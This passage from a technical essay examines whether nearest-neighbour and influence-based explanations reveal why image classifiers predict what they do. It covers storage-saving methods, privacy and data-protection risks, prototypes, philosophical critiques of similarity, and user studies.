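| LoRIF, medium store | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 seconds |
| LoGRA, large store | 0.312 | 574.9 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, large store | 0.343 | 511.0 GiB | 287 seconds |
| EK-FAC, recomputing the gradients | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |

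At the medium size, LoRIF has almost the same quality as LoGRA with about a ninth of the storage. But LoRIF's 16.6 GiB store has about a third less predictive quality than LoGRA's 574.9 GiB store. EK-FAC, which approximates H compactly and recomputes the gradients, has the best score in the table but takes 20 hours to answer the queries.

The representations in the top row took very little space, but their similarity was almost no help in predicting the effect of removing training texts, so nearest neighbours were a poor estimate of influence here. This result comes from one language model and doesn't give a figure for image classifiers, but it fits the earlier point that a close neighbour may have had little effect on the weights.

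Retraining larger models on many subsets was impractical, so Li and colleagues measured how much more likely a model became to produce the query's text after one more training step on the retrieved examples. On a model with 7 billion weights, LoRIF gave an average increase of 0.495% using 80.9 GiB of storage, compared with 0.546% for LoGRA using 1,638.6 GiB. With 647.4 GiB, LoRIF reached 0.986%. These tests covered only the data from supervised fine-tuning, a late stage of training, and not the far larger collection of text from the first stage.

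Heo and colleagues compress gradients further. They rescale each gradient using an approximation of H, keep its components along a limited number of informative directions, and store only the sign of each component, plus one average size per weight matrix. Suppose the components are (0.9, −0.4, 0.2, −0.5). The program stores the signs (+, −, +, −) and the average size, 0.5. If the query's components are (1, 0, 2, −1), the exact influence is 0.9 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.8, and the estimate from the stored signs is 0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.0. Storing only signs takes one bit per component instead of the usual 16, so the program can keep many more directions in the same space.

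Storing 2,048 signs per weight matrix takes about 115.6 KB per example for the 32-billion-weight model, roughly 540,000 times less than the full gradient. This figure excludes some matrices that all the examples share. One of these takes about 1 GB for each of the model's weight matrices. The 115.6 KB implies around 448 weight matrices, so the shared matrices take well over 400 GB in total. The compressed gradients would take up more space than the shared matrices only in a store of more than about four million examples. Building the store takes 0.247 seconds per example on a single high-end processor, or nearly three days for a million examples.

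The accuracy lost at this size is uncertain. On GPT-2, which Heo and colleagues could retrain, storing 384 KB per example gave a quality score close to that of an uncompressed method that used 162 MB. For the 32-billion-weight model, they could only check how closely the compressed rankings matched those of EK-FAC, which is itself an approximation. The match was still improving at the largest store they tried, so the smaller stores lose some of the ranking. On GPT-2, methods that matched EK-FAC more closely tended to predict retraining better, which gives this check some support.

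Both methods still need to compute a gradient for every training example first. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) avoids a separate pass by recording compressed gradients during training. This added 2.6% to the fine-tuning time of a language model with 1 billion weights and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. But these gradients were no better than simpler baselines, which included comparing representations, at finding mislabelled examples or examples planted to create a hidden flaw. A developer who only wants to find suspicious labels may not need to store gradients.

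In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) trained a small additional network to imitate a gradient-based influence ranking for image generators. The network converts the generator's internal outputs into a list of 768 numbers, which takes about 3 KB at four bytes each. An ordinary nearest-neighbour search can then find the influential images. This kept most of the original ranking's accuracy and reduced the computation per query by a factor of roughly 10,000 to 100,000. The approach might also work for classifiers, but these experiments were on generators.

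These compression methods don't remove the need to keep the images, because a list of signs can identify an influential photo but can't be used to display it.

### Private images

A chest scan classifier might respond to a doctor's query about one patient by showing three other patients' scans and diagnoses. That is more sensitive than displaying a forest path, which few people would object to.

Removing the names doesn't fully protect patients' privacy. Suppose someone has a copy of a scan and submits it to the classifier. If the scan is in the store, it should come back as its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, along with its label. That person then knows that the patient was in the training set and what the scan's diagnosis was. If the training set came from a clinic for one disease, even the patient's presence in it is sensitive.

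Someone could also copy the store by sending many queries. If each answer shows three neighbours, collecting all 15,488 trail photos would take at least 5,163 queries. In practice it would take more, because the answers would overlap and some photos might rarely appear as neighbours.

In a 2019 preprint on the privacy risks of model explanations, Shokri, Strobel and Zick found that an attacker could reconstruct significant parts of the training set from explanations that show influential training records. Minorities and unusual cases were more exposed than the majority. Their 2021 version focused on explanations that score the features of an input, and found that some of these can also reveal whether a record was in the training set. Showing a saliency map instead of training photos may therefore reduce the leak but not eliminate it.

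The law can also limit how long an owner may keep the images. Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions. Explaining predictions could be a legitimate purpose, but the organisation would have to justify keeping scans for it and could not keep them forever in case they proved useful. Keeping only the representations may not avoid these limits, since numbers computed from a scan can still be personal data if someone can link them to the patient.

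Nautiyal points out that the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs. These logs record how a system operates, so the duty alone is not a reason to keep the training images. A log that included the displayed neighbours would contain another copy of them, which the owner would also have to protect and eventually delete.

Deleting training examples can also make the explanations incomplete. If an owner removes a patient's scan from the store, the network's weights still reflect it until someone retrains the network or finds another way to undo its effect. Until then, the scan may influence predictions without appearing in an explanation. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, also concluded in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. The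 owner may therefore still have duties towards the people in the images after deleting them.

### Keeping fewer images

The simplest way to save storage is to discard near-duplicates. Each of the hiker's cameras took ten frames a second, so keeping every tenth frame would cut the trail photos from 474 MB to about 47 MB. Every discarded frame would be within about half a second of a kept one, and a viewer would probably notice little difference. This method would save less on a set of unrelated photos, which has fewer near-duplicates than video frames like these.

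A more general method is Hart's condensed nearest neighbour rule, from 1968, which keeps a subset that still classifies every training example correctly. It starts by storing one example, then goes through the others in order and adds each one whose nearest stored example has a different label. It repeats this until a full pass adds nothing.

The four photos from the earlier example show what this saves and loses. Suppose the program uses Euclidean distance and starts with photo D at (5, 0), labelled "centre". Photo A at (6, 8) is labelled "left", so D gives it the wrong label and the program adds A. B's nearest stored photo is then D, and C's is A. Both give the correct label, so the program leaves B and C out and stores only A and D. If it starts with A instead, it keeps A, B and C.

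For the query at (3, 4), the nearest neighbour in the full set was B, at a distance of 1.41 and with the label "centre". In the condensed set of A and D, it is D, which has the same label but is at a distance of 4.47, so the photo that a person sees is about three times as far away. The result also depends on the order of the photos. Hart's rule guarantees correct labels only for the training examples, so the condensed set can give new images different labels than the full set would. Because the program adds examples that the store misclassifies, it also tends to keep images near the boundary between classes, which can be less typical of their class.

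Another approach is to keep a random sample and train the network to use it. La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, in *Memory Wrap*, a method from 2021, replaced the last layer of a classifier with a part that looks at 100 random training images as well as the new one. It works in four steps:

1. The network computes a representation of the new image and of each image in the memory.
2. A function called sparsemax turns their cosine similarities to the new image into weights that add up to 1, and gives many images a weight of exactly 0. Similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, for example, become weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.
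3. The program adds up the memory representations, each multiplied by its weight.
4. A small network with one hidden layer receives this sum alongside the representation of the new image and predicts a label.

The images with positive weights contribute to the prediction, unlike neighbours that are only displayed beside it. However, the small network also uses the new image's own representation, so the memory images only partly explain the label.

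La Rosa and colleagues compared this with standard classifiers over 15 runs. Trained on only 1,000 images of house numbers, a network called MobileNet-v2 was right 42.7% of the time without the memory and 66.9% with it. With the full training sets, the memory made little difference. On small photos of animals and vehicles, for example, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.5%. The method therefore saves storage and, when training data are scarce, also improves accuracy.

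The memory image with the highest weight usually belonged to the class that the network predicted. With 5,000 training images, it did so for 94.6% of the house numbers and 88.5% of the animals and vehicles. When the network predicted a different class for the top image, it was much less accurate, at 49.0% on house numbers and 45.8% on animals and vehicles. An owner could use such disagreements as a warning, like the split votes in the trail classifier.

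A hundred trail photos would take 3.1 MB, about six times the size of the network. But La Rosa and colleagues drew a new random memory from the training set for each batch of images, during both training and testing, and averaged their test accuracy over five repetitions to limit the effect of the draw. Continuing to draw new memories requires keeping the whole training set. Saving space requires fixing one memory, and then every explanation comes from the same 100 images.

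Those images will often be poor matches. A random 100 of the 15,488 trail photos would have only about a 6% chance of including any of a query's ten nearest neighbours. A memory with ten images per class would help to cover the classes, but for ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would need 10,000 photos, or about 1.5 GB. The method also requires training the network with the memory in place, so it can't explain an already trained classifier without changing it. La Rosa and colleagues name the memory space for the samples and their gradients as a limitation.

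### Replacing the images with prototypes

A network can also learn its own examples. The 2017 network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* classifies an image by its distance to a few prototypes, which are learned lists of numbers. Fifteen prototypes of 200 numbers each would take 12 KB, compared with 12.4 MB for the representations of the trail photos. A decoder, which reverses the encoder's compression, turns the prototypes into pictures, so the owner can show them without keeping the training set.

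These pictures are not training images, but they should look plausible because the network has to place each prototype close to the encoding of at least one training image during training. A prototype close to the encoding of one patient's scan might also decode to something very like that scan, so learning prototypes doesn't guarantee privacy. A larger drawback is that a few prototypes can show what is typical of a class, but not the one unusual training image that best matches an unusual query.

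Later prototype networks learned parts of images instead of whole ones, and many had to keep data from which to cut the example patches. They also need a special design and new training, which can raise or lower accuracy. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares one such network, ST-ProtoPNet, with an ordinary ResNet-50. ST-ProtoPNet was more accurate at identifying bird species (88.0% against 78.7%) but less accurate on dog breeds (83.3% against 87.4%).

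ProDG uses an existing image generator, FLUX.1-schnell, to create prototypes for an already trained classifier without any of its training data. The method first looks for separate directions in the classifier's representation that might correspond to different image features. It then adjusts the numeric prompts given to the generator until the pictures produce a strong output in one chosen direction and little in the others. Borycki and colleagues measure this with "purity", which is the output in the chosen direction divided by the length of the whole representation at the same place in the image.

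For the query representation (3, 4) from the earlier example, the purity of the second number is 4/5 = 0.8. ProDG can rotate the axes so that the same representation becomes (0, 5), which raises the purity of the second number to 1. The old weights for "left" were (0.1, 1), and rotating them in the same way gives (−0.52, 0.86). The score is 0.86 × 5 = 4.3, exactly as before. In general, if U is the rotation, W the final layer's weights and z the representation, then

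(WUᵀ)(Uz) = Wz

because UᵀU leaves every list of numbers unchanged. The rotated classifier therefore makes the same predictions as the original one. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet stays at 80.8%, for example, whereas InfoDisent, an earlier method that alters the network, reduces it to 67.8%.

The identical accuracy confirms that ProDG doesn't change the classifier, but not that the generated pictures explain it. To choose which directions to display, ProDG sets negative outputs to zero and then ranks the directions by their contributions to the predicted class. The rotation can produce negative outputs that affect the score, but the ranking leaves them out.

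Borycki and colleagues also ran a user study in which people tried to distinguish prototypes for classes that strongly activated the relevant directions from prototypes for random classes. On ImageNet photos, they succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 57% and 59% for two other methods, EPIC and InfoDisent. Accuracy was lower on bird species, which look more alike. Each participant judged only three ImageNet photos and three bird photos. The results suggest that the pictures contain useful information about the class, but people can match a picture to a class without knowing how the classifier recognised it.

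ProDG avoids keeping the training set, but it doesn't always save space. FLUX.1-schnell has about 12 billion weights, which take up 24 GB at two bytes each, about 50 times the size of all the trail photos. The adjusted prompts for the 2,048 directions of a ResNet-50 would add about 4.8 GB at four bytes per number. Together, the weights and prompts take up much less space than 193 GB of ImageNet photos. An owner could also generate ten pictures per direction in advance, store them in about 3 GB, and no longer need the generator.

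Borycki and colleagues warn that the generator may fail to draw a feature outside what it learned, and that specialised fields would need their own generators. This affects the cases where privacy matters most. A hospital, for example, might have to find a generator for chest scans or train one, which would itself require chest scans.

Generated prototypes also can't reveal labelling mistakes as training images can, because a generated picture has no training label to check. When the handwriting network read a 6 as a 0, the nearest training images included sixes that someone had labelled as zeros.

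## Why does a similar image leave the responsible feature unnamed?

An exact search of every training image, using representations updated after each retraining, returns the right neighbours for the chosen layer and distance. A person looking at those neighbours still doesn't know which image feature is responsible for the prediction. An image feature here is a property that a person can name, such as a ball or a green background, rather than a single number in a representation. It is responsible if changing it, while keeping the rest of the image fixed, changes the prediction.

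The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two images with close representations usually share many image features.
2. A distance combines all the differences between two representations into one number, so a list of neighbours gives the amount of closeness but not its source.
3. A prediction can depend on some of the shared features and not on others.
4. Therefore, the same list of neighbours fits many hypotheses about the responsible feature.

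Not all neighbours share many features with the query. Some of the late-layer neighbours that Dong and colleagues found for a blue car hardly looked like it, which leaves fewer candidates for the responsible feature. But people usually find neighbours convincing because they look so much like the query, and those neighbours share many features with it.

The number of hypotheses grows quickly with the number of shared features. If a photo and its neighbours share a rock face, a bright sky and a path, the network could be relying on any one of these, any two or all three, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 possibilities. With ten shared features there are 1,023. People can also list only the features they notice. If the camera that took the "left" trail photos had produced slightly warmer colours than the other two cameras, those photos would have shared a faint tint that few viewers would have thought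 of.

Adding neighbours removes fewer hypotheses about which feature is responsible than one might expect. The rock face in the query could be responsible for the label "left" even if a neighbour has no rock face, because a network can also give that label to photos with a certain kind of path. Very close neighbours remove the fewest hypotheses. Two frames that the hiker's camera took a tenth of a second apart share practically every nameable feature, so comparing them does little to show which feature is responsible.

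### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a general version of this argument in his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". He argued that calling two things similar tells us little until someone specifies how they are similar. In one of his examples, a bystander at an airport may compare luggage by shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about its destination and owner. Which bags are most alike therefore depends on who is comparing them and why. Once someone specifies the property being compared, "similar" adds nothing, because two bags that are similar in weight are just bags that weigh about the same.

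Counting shared properties doesn't solve the problem. Goodman pointed out that if membership of any group counts as a property, any two things share the same number of properties. In a world of three things, any two are both in exactly two groups, the pair itself and the group of all three. In a world of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² groups. So one pair can be more alike than another only if some properties count for more than others.

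The psychologists Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner replied in "Respects for Similarity" (1993). They accepted that similarity depends on the respects in which things are compared, but argued that comparing two things helps determine those respects, so similarity can still explain a good deal about how people think. In one experiment, people tended to describe an ambiguous figure as having three prongs when they compared it with a figure that clearly had three, and four prongs when they compared it with one that had four.

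This reply partly works for nearest neighbours. The layer and the distance measure determine how much each difference counts, so "close in the penultimate layer by cosine distance" is a precise statement, even if nobody can put into words how the images are alike. But people who look at the photos make their own comparison and can pick out different similarities. Poché and colleagues give the example of two things that are both red and round, where a person may think the colour matters while the model relies on the shape. The experiment with the prongs suggests that the choice of neighbours may also affect which features a person notices in the query.

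### Two networks with identical neighbours

A list of neighbours can fail to show which feature is responsible for a prediction, even when every number in the representation has a known meaning. In an invented example, two networks sort sports photos into "football" and "swimming". Both represent each photo with the same two numbers from 0 to 10, a ball number (how clearly a ball is visible) and a green number (how green the background is).

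The networks differ only in their final layer. The ball network uses the ball number as its score for "football", and the grass network uses the green number. Both give "swimming" a fixed score of 5, so each predicts "football" when its football score is above 5.

The query is a photo with a ball number of 8 and a green number of 7. The store holds five training photos:

| Stored photo | Ball number | Green number | Label | Euclidean distance to query |
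|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 7 | 8 | football | 1.41 |
| F | 6 | 7 | football | 2.00 |
| G | 8 | 10 | football | 3.00 |
| H | 1 | 2 | swimming | 8.60 |
| J | 0 | 1 | swimming | 10.00 |

Both networks label all five stored photos correctly, and both predict "football" for the query. With k = 3, both have the neighbours E, F and G, in that order. The neighbours are the same because the search uses only the representations.

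Now someone edits the query. Suppose that removing the ball changes only the ball number, and that replacing the grass with sand changes only the green number. The predictions are then:

| Query | Representation | Ball network | Grass network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo | (8, 7) | football | football |
| Ball removed | (0, 7) | swimming | football |
| Grass replaced with sand | (8, 0) | football | swimming |

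The responsible feature is the ball in the ball network and the green background in the grass network. A person who concludes from photos E, F and G that the ball was responsible is therefore right only about the ball network.

The same reasoning applies to any distance and any value of k. If a procedure uses only the representations and labels of the stored photos and the representation of the query, it must give the same answer for both networks, so any single feature it names will be wrong for at least one of them. Adding the networks' predictions on the original photos doesn't help, because the two networks agree on all of them. The neighbours' labels also match both networks' predictions perfectly.

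Searching again after removing the ball doesn't distinguish the networks either. The nearest photo is now H, at a distance of 5.10, followed by F and J, both at 6.00. Two of these three are swimming photos, but removing the ball changed the prediction only in the ball network; the grass network still predicts "football". Determining whether the prediction changed requires looking at the network's output for the edited photo.

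If the neighbours voted on the label, as they do in the trail classifier, the vote would replace both final layers, leaving only one classifier. The neighbours would then fully account for the label, but a viewer would still not know whether those photos were nearest because of the ball, the grass or both.

### What weighting repairs

The search in this example ignores the final layer, which is the only place where the networks differ. COLE, Kenny and Keane's method of comparing contributions to the score, takes the final layer into account. For the ball network, the query's contributions to "football" are (8, 0), and for the grass network they are (0, 7). Photos H and J get contributions of (0, 0), because both networks predict "swimming" for them and the score for "swimming" is fixed. The distances become:

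| Stored photo | Unweighted | Weighted, ball network | Weighted, grass network |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 2.00 | 2 | 0 |
| G | 3.00 | 0 | 3 |
| H | 8.60 | 8 | 7 |
| J | 10.00 | 8 | 7 |

The two networks now rank the photos differently. Photo G comes first for the ball network because its ball is exactly as visible as the one in the query, and photo F comes first for the grass network because its background is exactly as green. This is an improvement because each ranking now depends on the number that its network uses.

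But a viewer sees photos rather than numbers, and G and F both show a ball on grass. With k = 3, the two lists contain the same three photos in a different order. The viewer would have to notice whether the closest photo matches the query slightly better in the size of the ball or in the colour of the grass.

A more varied training set would help. Suppose it also held a photo of beach football with a ball number of 8 and a green number of 0. For the ball network, the photo's weighted distance to the query would be 0, tying it with G for nearest. A viewer who saw the ball on sand would then have some evidence that the grass wasn't necessary. For the grass network, the distance would be 7, and the network would call the photo "swimming".

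No such photo exists if balls and green backgrounds always occur together in the data. In the extreme case, the ball number and the green number are equal in every photo, including the query. If this shared value is b in the query and b′ in a stored football photo, the weighted distance between them is |b − b′| for both the ball network and the grass network. The two weighted lists therefore contain the same photos at the same distances, so again they cannot show whether a network relies on the ball or the grass.

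Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two networks in that case either, because they make the same number of mistakes on the training set and on any test set in which the ball and the background appear together. To tell the networks apart, someone has to find or make a photo in which only the ball or only the background changes.

Unlike the network in the example, real networks have penultimate layers that output hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers. A program can identify which numbers contributed most to the closeness of two photos, but someone would still have to work out what each number responds to, and it may respond to several image features at once. Yeh and colleagues' method has the same problem because it splits the score among whole training images, not among their features.

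### Paths, rock walls and shadows

Lee and colleagues picked out six of the trail classifier's test photos whose neighbours they found interesting. Two of these photos show a path, but their neighbours show rock walls. The researchers attribute the match to colour and texture. They point out that the confusion is serious because a drone should fly towards a path and turn away from a wall. They think part of the problem is that the classifier doesn't account for depth, and they suggest adding depth estimation in future work.

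Colour and texture are plausible explanations, but there are others. The path and the walls might fill the same part of the frame, or each might have a long edge at the same angle. The photos are also very small, so much of the fine detail that distinguishes gravel from rock may be lost before a photo reaches the network.

The right fix depends on which guess is correct. If the network relies on colour, training on photos with altered colours might reduce the confusion. If it relies on the angle of an edge, that training wouldn't help, but depth estimates could. A developer can't tell which fix to try from the photos or the distances printed above them.

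Another test photo had three neighbours with dark areas near the bottom and light skies near the top. Lee and colleagues thought a person might find the third neighbour very dissimilar because of its mountainous landscape, and concluded that the lighting had played a strong role. In another photo, the shadow of a tree lay across the path, and the classifier matched it with the silhouette of a tree against the sky. They again attributed the match to lighting and shadow, but the tree's shape or its position in the frame could also explain it.

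Lee and colleagues did not test these explanations, for instance by brightening the lower half of a photo or removing the shadow and running the photo through the classifier again. The explanations are still useful as hypotheses, and few people would have thought to compare paths with rock walls without seeing the neighbours. But the paper presents them as findings. Lee and colleagues write that the lighting "plays a strong role in determining similarity", a causal claim based on a few photos that share that lighting.

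The trail classifier is a favourable case for explanation by example because its neighbours determine the label. Even so, Lee and colleagues had to guess why those photos were nearest.

In medicine, a wrong guess about which feature made two images similar could be harder to notice. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) describes a system that returned similar training images as explanations. On a set of MRI scans, the returned images showed similar atrophy, or wasting of tissue, as a doctor would hope. But in some cases the similarity depended on the images' spatial orientation. A doctor who saw only the returned scans could easily attribute the match to atrophy when it was partly due to orientation.

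### Can people see the shared feature for themselves?

Defenders of plain neighbours can fairly reply that people may not need a program to name the feature, because they are good at spotting what several pictures have in common. If the neighbours of a football photo showed a ball on a beach, a ball in a gym and a ball in a street, most people would reasonably infer that the ball was the responsible feature.

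The reply is weaker when the neighbours share many features, because people may then pick the one that matters most to them. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this confirmation bias in how people read saliency maps. If a map highlights an object, people may conclude that the network uses the object, even though it may use features that they would not. Neighbours without any highlighting leave at least as much room for this mistake. For example, someone who knows that football needs a ball will probably assume that the network uses the ball to recognise football.

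User studies can test the reply, but their results depend on whether they measure preference, accuracy or identification. Preference is how much people like an explanation. Accuracy, in these studies, is how often people correctly judge whether the network's label is right. Identification is how often they correctly name the responsible feature. An explanation can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

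In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues collected 4,970 responses from 455 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question showed an input, the network's prediction and two explanations, and the participant chose the better explanation. For small photos of animals and vehicles, participants chose nearest neighbours in 89.6% of the comparisons that offered them. The alternatives included saliency maps and other methods that highlight parts of the photo. Participants chose the next most popular method, a heatmap called Grad-CAM++, in 50.8% of its comparisons.

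Neighbours also won 70.9% of their comparisons for spoken words and 84.8% for heartbeat recordings, but only 43.7% for short texts, where people preferred a method that highlights words.

The heartbeat result probably doesn't come from people recognising the responsible feature. The researchers thought the average participant was unlikely to understand these recordings well enough to check the network's label, so they supplied the true label in the control questions. People can see that two recordings look alike without knowing which part of a heartbeat is abnormal.

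Jeyakumar and colleagues also describe how an explanation can become less popular because it identifies an unexpected feature. For a photo of an aeroplane in the sky, a highlighting method might mark the sky as the most important part, while a person might prefer the aeroplane to define the label. If the network does rely on the sky, the less popular explanation is more informative. Neighbours that show other aeroplanes in other skies would let the person keep believing the aeroplane was responsible. The researchers caution that their results show which methods appeal to people without knowledge of machine learning, not which methods are better.

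*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reported three controlled user studies of neighbours found with COLE. The explanations affected only how people perceived the network's errors. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), an earlier paper from the same research group, shows the direction of the effect. In two experiments with a total of 349 participants, people who were shown neighbours considered the network's misclassifications of handwritten digits more correct. When the network's error rate rose above 4%, people trusted the network less and considered it less correct and less reasonable.

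COLE's neighbours tend to have the predicted label, so a search for a 6 that the network reads as a 0 will usually return the images labelled 0 that most resemble that 6. These make the mistake look more understandable, and some participants may have meant just that when they rated a wrong label as more correct. But people can find an error understandable without knowing which stroke caused it, and higher ratings for wrong labels are a bad sign for anyone who wants people to catch mistakes.

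The evidence that neighbours can improve people's judgements comes from *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). They asked 320 ordinary users whether a network had labelled a photo correctly. Everyone saw the photo, the predicted label and the network's confidence score. One group saw nothing else, three groups also saw a heatmap, and one group also saw the photo's three nearest neighbours among the training photos of the predicted class. One of the heatmaps marked the most conspicuous object in the photo and came from a separate program that didn't use the classifier.

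Some participants judged photos from ImageNet, and others judged photos of 120 dog breeds. Their average accuracy was:

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and heatmap of the conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

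The pool contained equal numbers of photos the network labelled correctly, photos it misclassified and adversarial photos it also misclassified. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%. On ImageNet, the group with neighbours scored about nine points more than that and 3.6 points more than the group with only the confidence score. On dog breeds, every group did worse than someone rejecting every label, and the neighbours lowered accuracy.

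The adversarial photos seem to account for much of the harm. On ordinary dog photos, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown neighbours reached 82.9% accuracy. No other group did as well, and a program that accepted or rejected the network's labels according to their confidence reached 81.1%. On the adversarial photos, the neighbours often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the true one, and people tended to accept the wrong label.

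In one example from the study, the network labelled a photo of a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The three nearest lorikeets had a distinct blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photo lacked, so a participant could see that the label was wrong. The neighbours were useful for checking the label, but they didn't show why the network had chosen it.

The heatmap of the conspicuous object supports this reading. It contained no information about the classifier, yet on ImageNet Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference in people's accuracy between it and the two heatmaps that did. Accuracy on this task is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation reflects what the network computed. The neighbours come from the network's own representation, and they added something beyond random examples of the predicted class, since every group saw three of those before each question. But a picture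 can improve accuracy by helping a person recognise a bird or a dog, whether or not the network used the same features.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%, but the groups were too small for a firm comparison. Experts who saw neighbours scored almost the same as ordinary users who saw them, so knowing how the search works seems to have made little difference.

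Knowing the subject may matter more. Ford and Keane (2022) studied 96 people's reactions to neighbours for familiar digits and for digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants couldn't read. Familiarity considerably affected how long people took and how correct and helpful they found what they saw. This is a problem for the claim that people can see the shared feature for themselves, because someone who doesn't know which strokes distinguish two characters will have trouble saying which of them the neighbours share. Expertise doesn't fully solve the problem, because the network may not be using the strokes that an expert knows ought to matter.

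None of these studies asked people to name the responsible feature and then checked the answer against the network. More recent work has come closer to individual features, but it hasn't tested whether people can name the responsible one. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) marked parts of the images, but its user study reports how correct people felt ambiguous classifications were. Borycki and colleagues' 2026 study of generated prototypes asked people to match pictures with classes.

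A direct test would need networks whose responsible feature the researchers already knew, such as the ball network and the grass network. Participants would see the query, the prediction and the three unweighted neighbours, and would say whether removing the ball would change the prediction. The right answer is yes for the ball network and no for the grass network. Since the pictures are the same, anyone who gives the same answer for both networks is right about only one and scores 50%, which is chance. Looking more closely or knowing more about football wouldn't raise that score. The same participants could score 100% if asked whether the labels were correct, because almost anyone can tell football from swimming.

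## Can the shared feature be marked or named?

A viewer may not be able to tell from the photos alone whether the ball or the grass matters. Some methods add marks showing where two images match. Others identify a direction in the representation that the images share, or name the shared feature.

### Marking where two images match

In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, from 2023, Kenny, Delaney and Keane draw one box around an important part of the query and another around the most similar part of a training image. Their main method uses the grid of numbers that a convolutional layer outputs. In ResNet-50, the last such layer outputs 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each, and the average over the 49 positions is the penultimate representation. The method has five steps:

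1. At each position in the query, the program multiplies the 2,048 numbers by the final layer's weights for the predicted class and adds up the results. This sum is the position's importance. The average importance over the grid is the class score, apart from a constant.
2. It selects the most important position.
3. It retrieves the query's 50 nearest neighbours.
4. In each neighbour, it ignores every position with less than a fifth of the importance of that image's top position.
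5. Among all the remaining positions in the 50 images, it finds the one whose numbers are closest to those at the query's selected position, and puts a box around both regions.

The person therefore sees the training image with the best matching part, which may not be the nearest neighbour overall. Step 4 prevents irrelevant matches. For example, if a neighbour's top position has an importance of 10, this step rules out a patch of sky with an importance of 1, however well the patch matches.

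A second, slower method works on networks without such a grid. It divides an image into about 30 patches, enlarges each patch to full size and runs it through the network separately. In one example, the network labelled a zebra "fence". The boxes linked the blue background and grassy field behind the zebra to similar scenery in photos of fences. This suggests that the network mistakenly associates such scenery with fences, which a developer could investigate.

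To check whether such regions mattered, the researchers covered them in the training images, trained the network further and measured its accuracy on test photos. When they covered the regions marked by the patch method, accuracy on bird species was 45.9%, compared with 61.6% when they covered random patches. On ImageNet the difference was much smaller, 65.7% against 68.4%. The marked regions therefore held much of the information needed to identify birds, but on ImageNet they were only slightly more useful than random ones.

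They also ran a user study with 163 people. Each person saw 32 ImageNet photos, 24 of which the network had misclassified, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the label was correct. Every photo came with one training image as an explanation. The researchers split the 24 misclassified photos into two sets of 12, A and B. One group of 82 people saw boxes only on set B, and the other 81 saw them only on set A.

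With boxes, the average rating was 1.93 for set B and 1.77 for set A (p = 0.03). The researchers take this as evidence that boxes affect how people perceive certain errors. But both averages come from explanations with boxes, so the difference could be due to the photos. They mention in a footnote that set B received higher ratings in general.

They then looked separately at the ambiguous errors, which had average ratings above 2. For the four in set B, the average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without (p = 0.036). This does compare boxes with no boxes, but it uses only four photos, which the researchers chose after seeing the ratings. They also used a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07. They report no similar difference for the three ambiguous errors in set A.

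If the effect is real, it makes sense. The network had labelled one ambiguous photo, of a pot pie decorated with lemons, as "lemon". The box marked a lemon, so people could see that the label was partly right. However, the box would have suited a network that relied on the yellow colour just as well as one that relied on the pattern of the pulp.

### Marking only what affects the score

A box covers a whole region even if the score depends on only a few of the numbers there. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) mark the pixels that affect the shared and relevant numbers. They wanted to know why certain objects activate macaque brain cells that respond mostly to bodies. They modelled the response at each recording site as a weighted sum of numbers from a layer of ResNet-50, the same form as a class score.

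Let q and p be the representations of two images, and let wᵢ be the weight of number i in the response. The contributions are then wᵢqᵢ and wᵢpᵢ, as in COLE. The method gives number i the weight

βᵢ = (wᵢqᵢ)(wᵢpᵢ) / (length of q's contribution list × length of p's contribution list)

The weight βᵢ is large only if the i-th number is high in both images and strongly affects the response. For each number, the program makes a map of the pixels that would change it most. It scales these maps to equal strength and adds them together, weighted by βᵢ. The weights add up to the cosine similarity of the two contribution lists, and the strength of the final map can't exceed that similarity, so a poor match produces a faint map.

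The method can separate the ball network from the grass network. The query was (8, 7) and photo E was (7, 8). In the ball network, the contributions are (8, 0) for the query and (7, 0) for photo E, so β = (1, 0) and the map marks only pixels that affect the ball number. In the grass network, β = (0, 1) and the map marks only pixels that affect the green number. A viewer could tell the maps apart because the ball and the grass are in different places.

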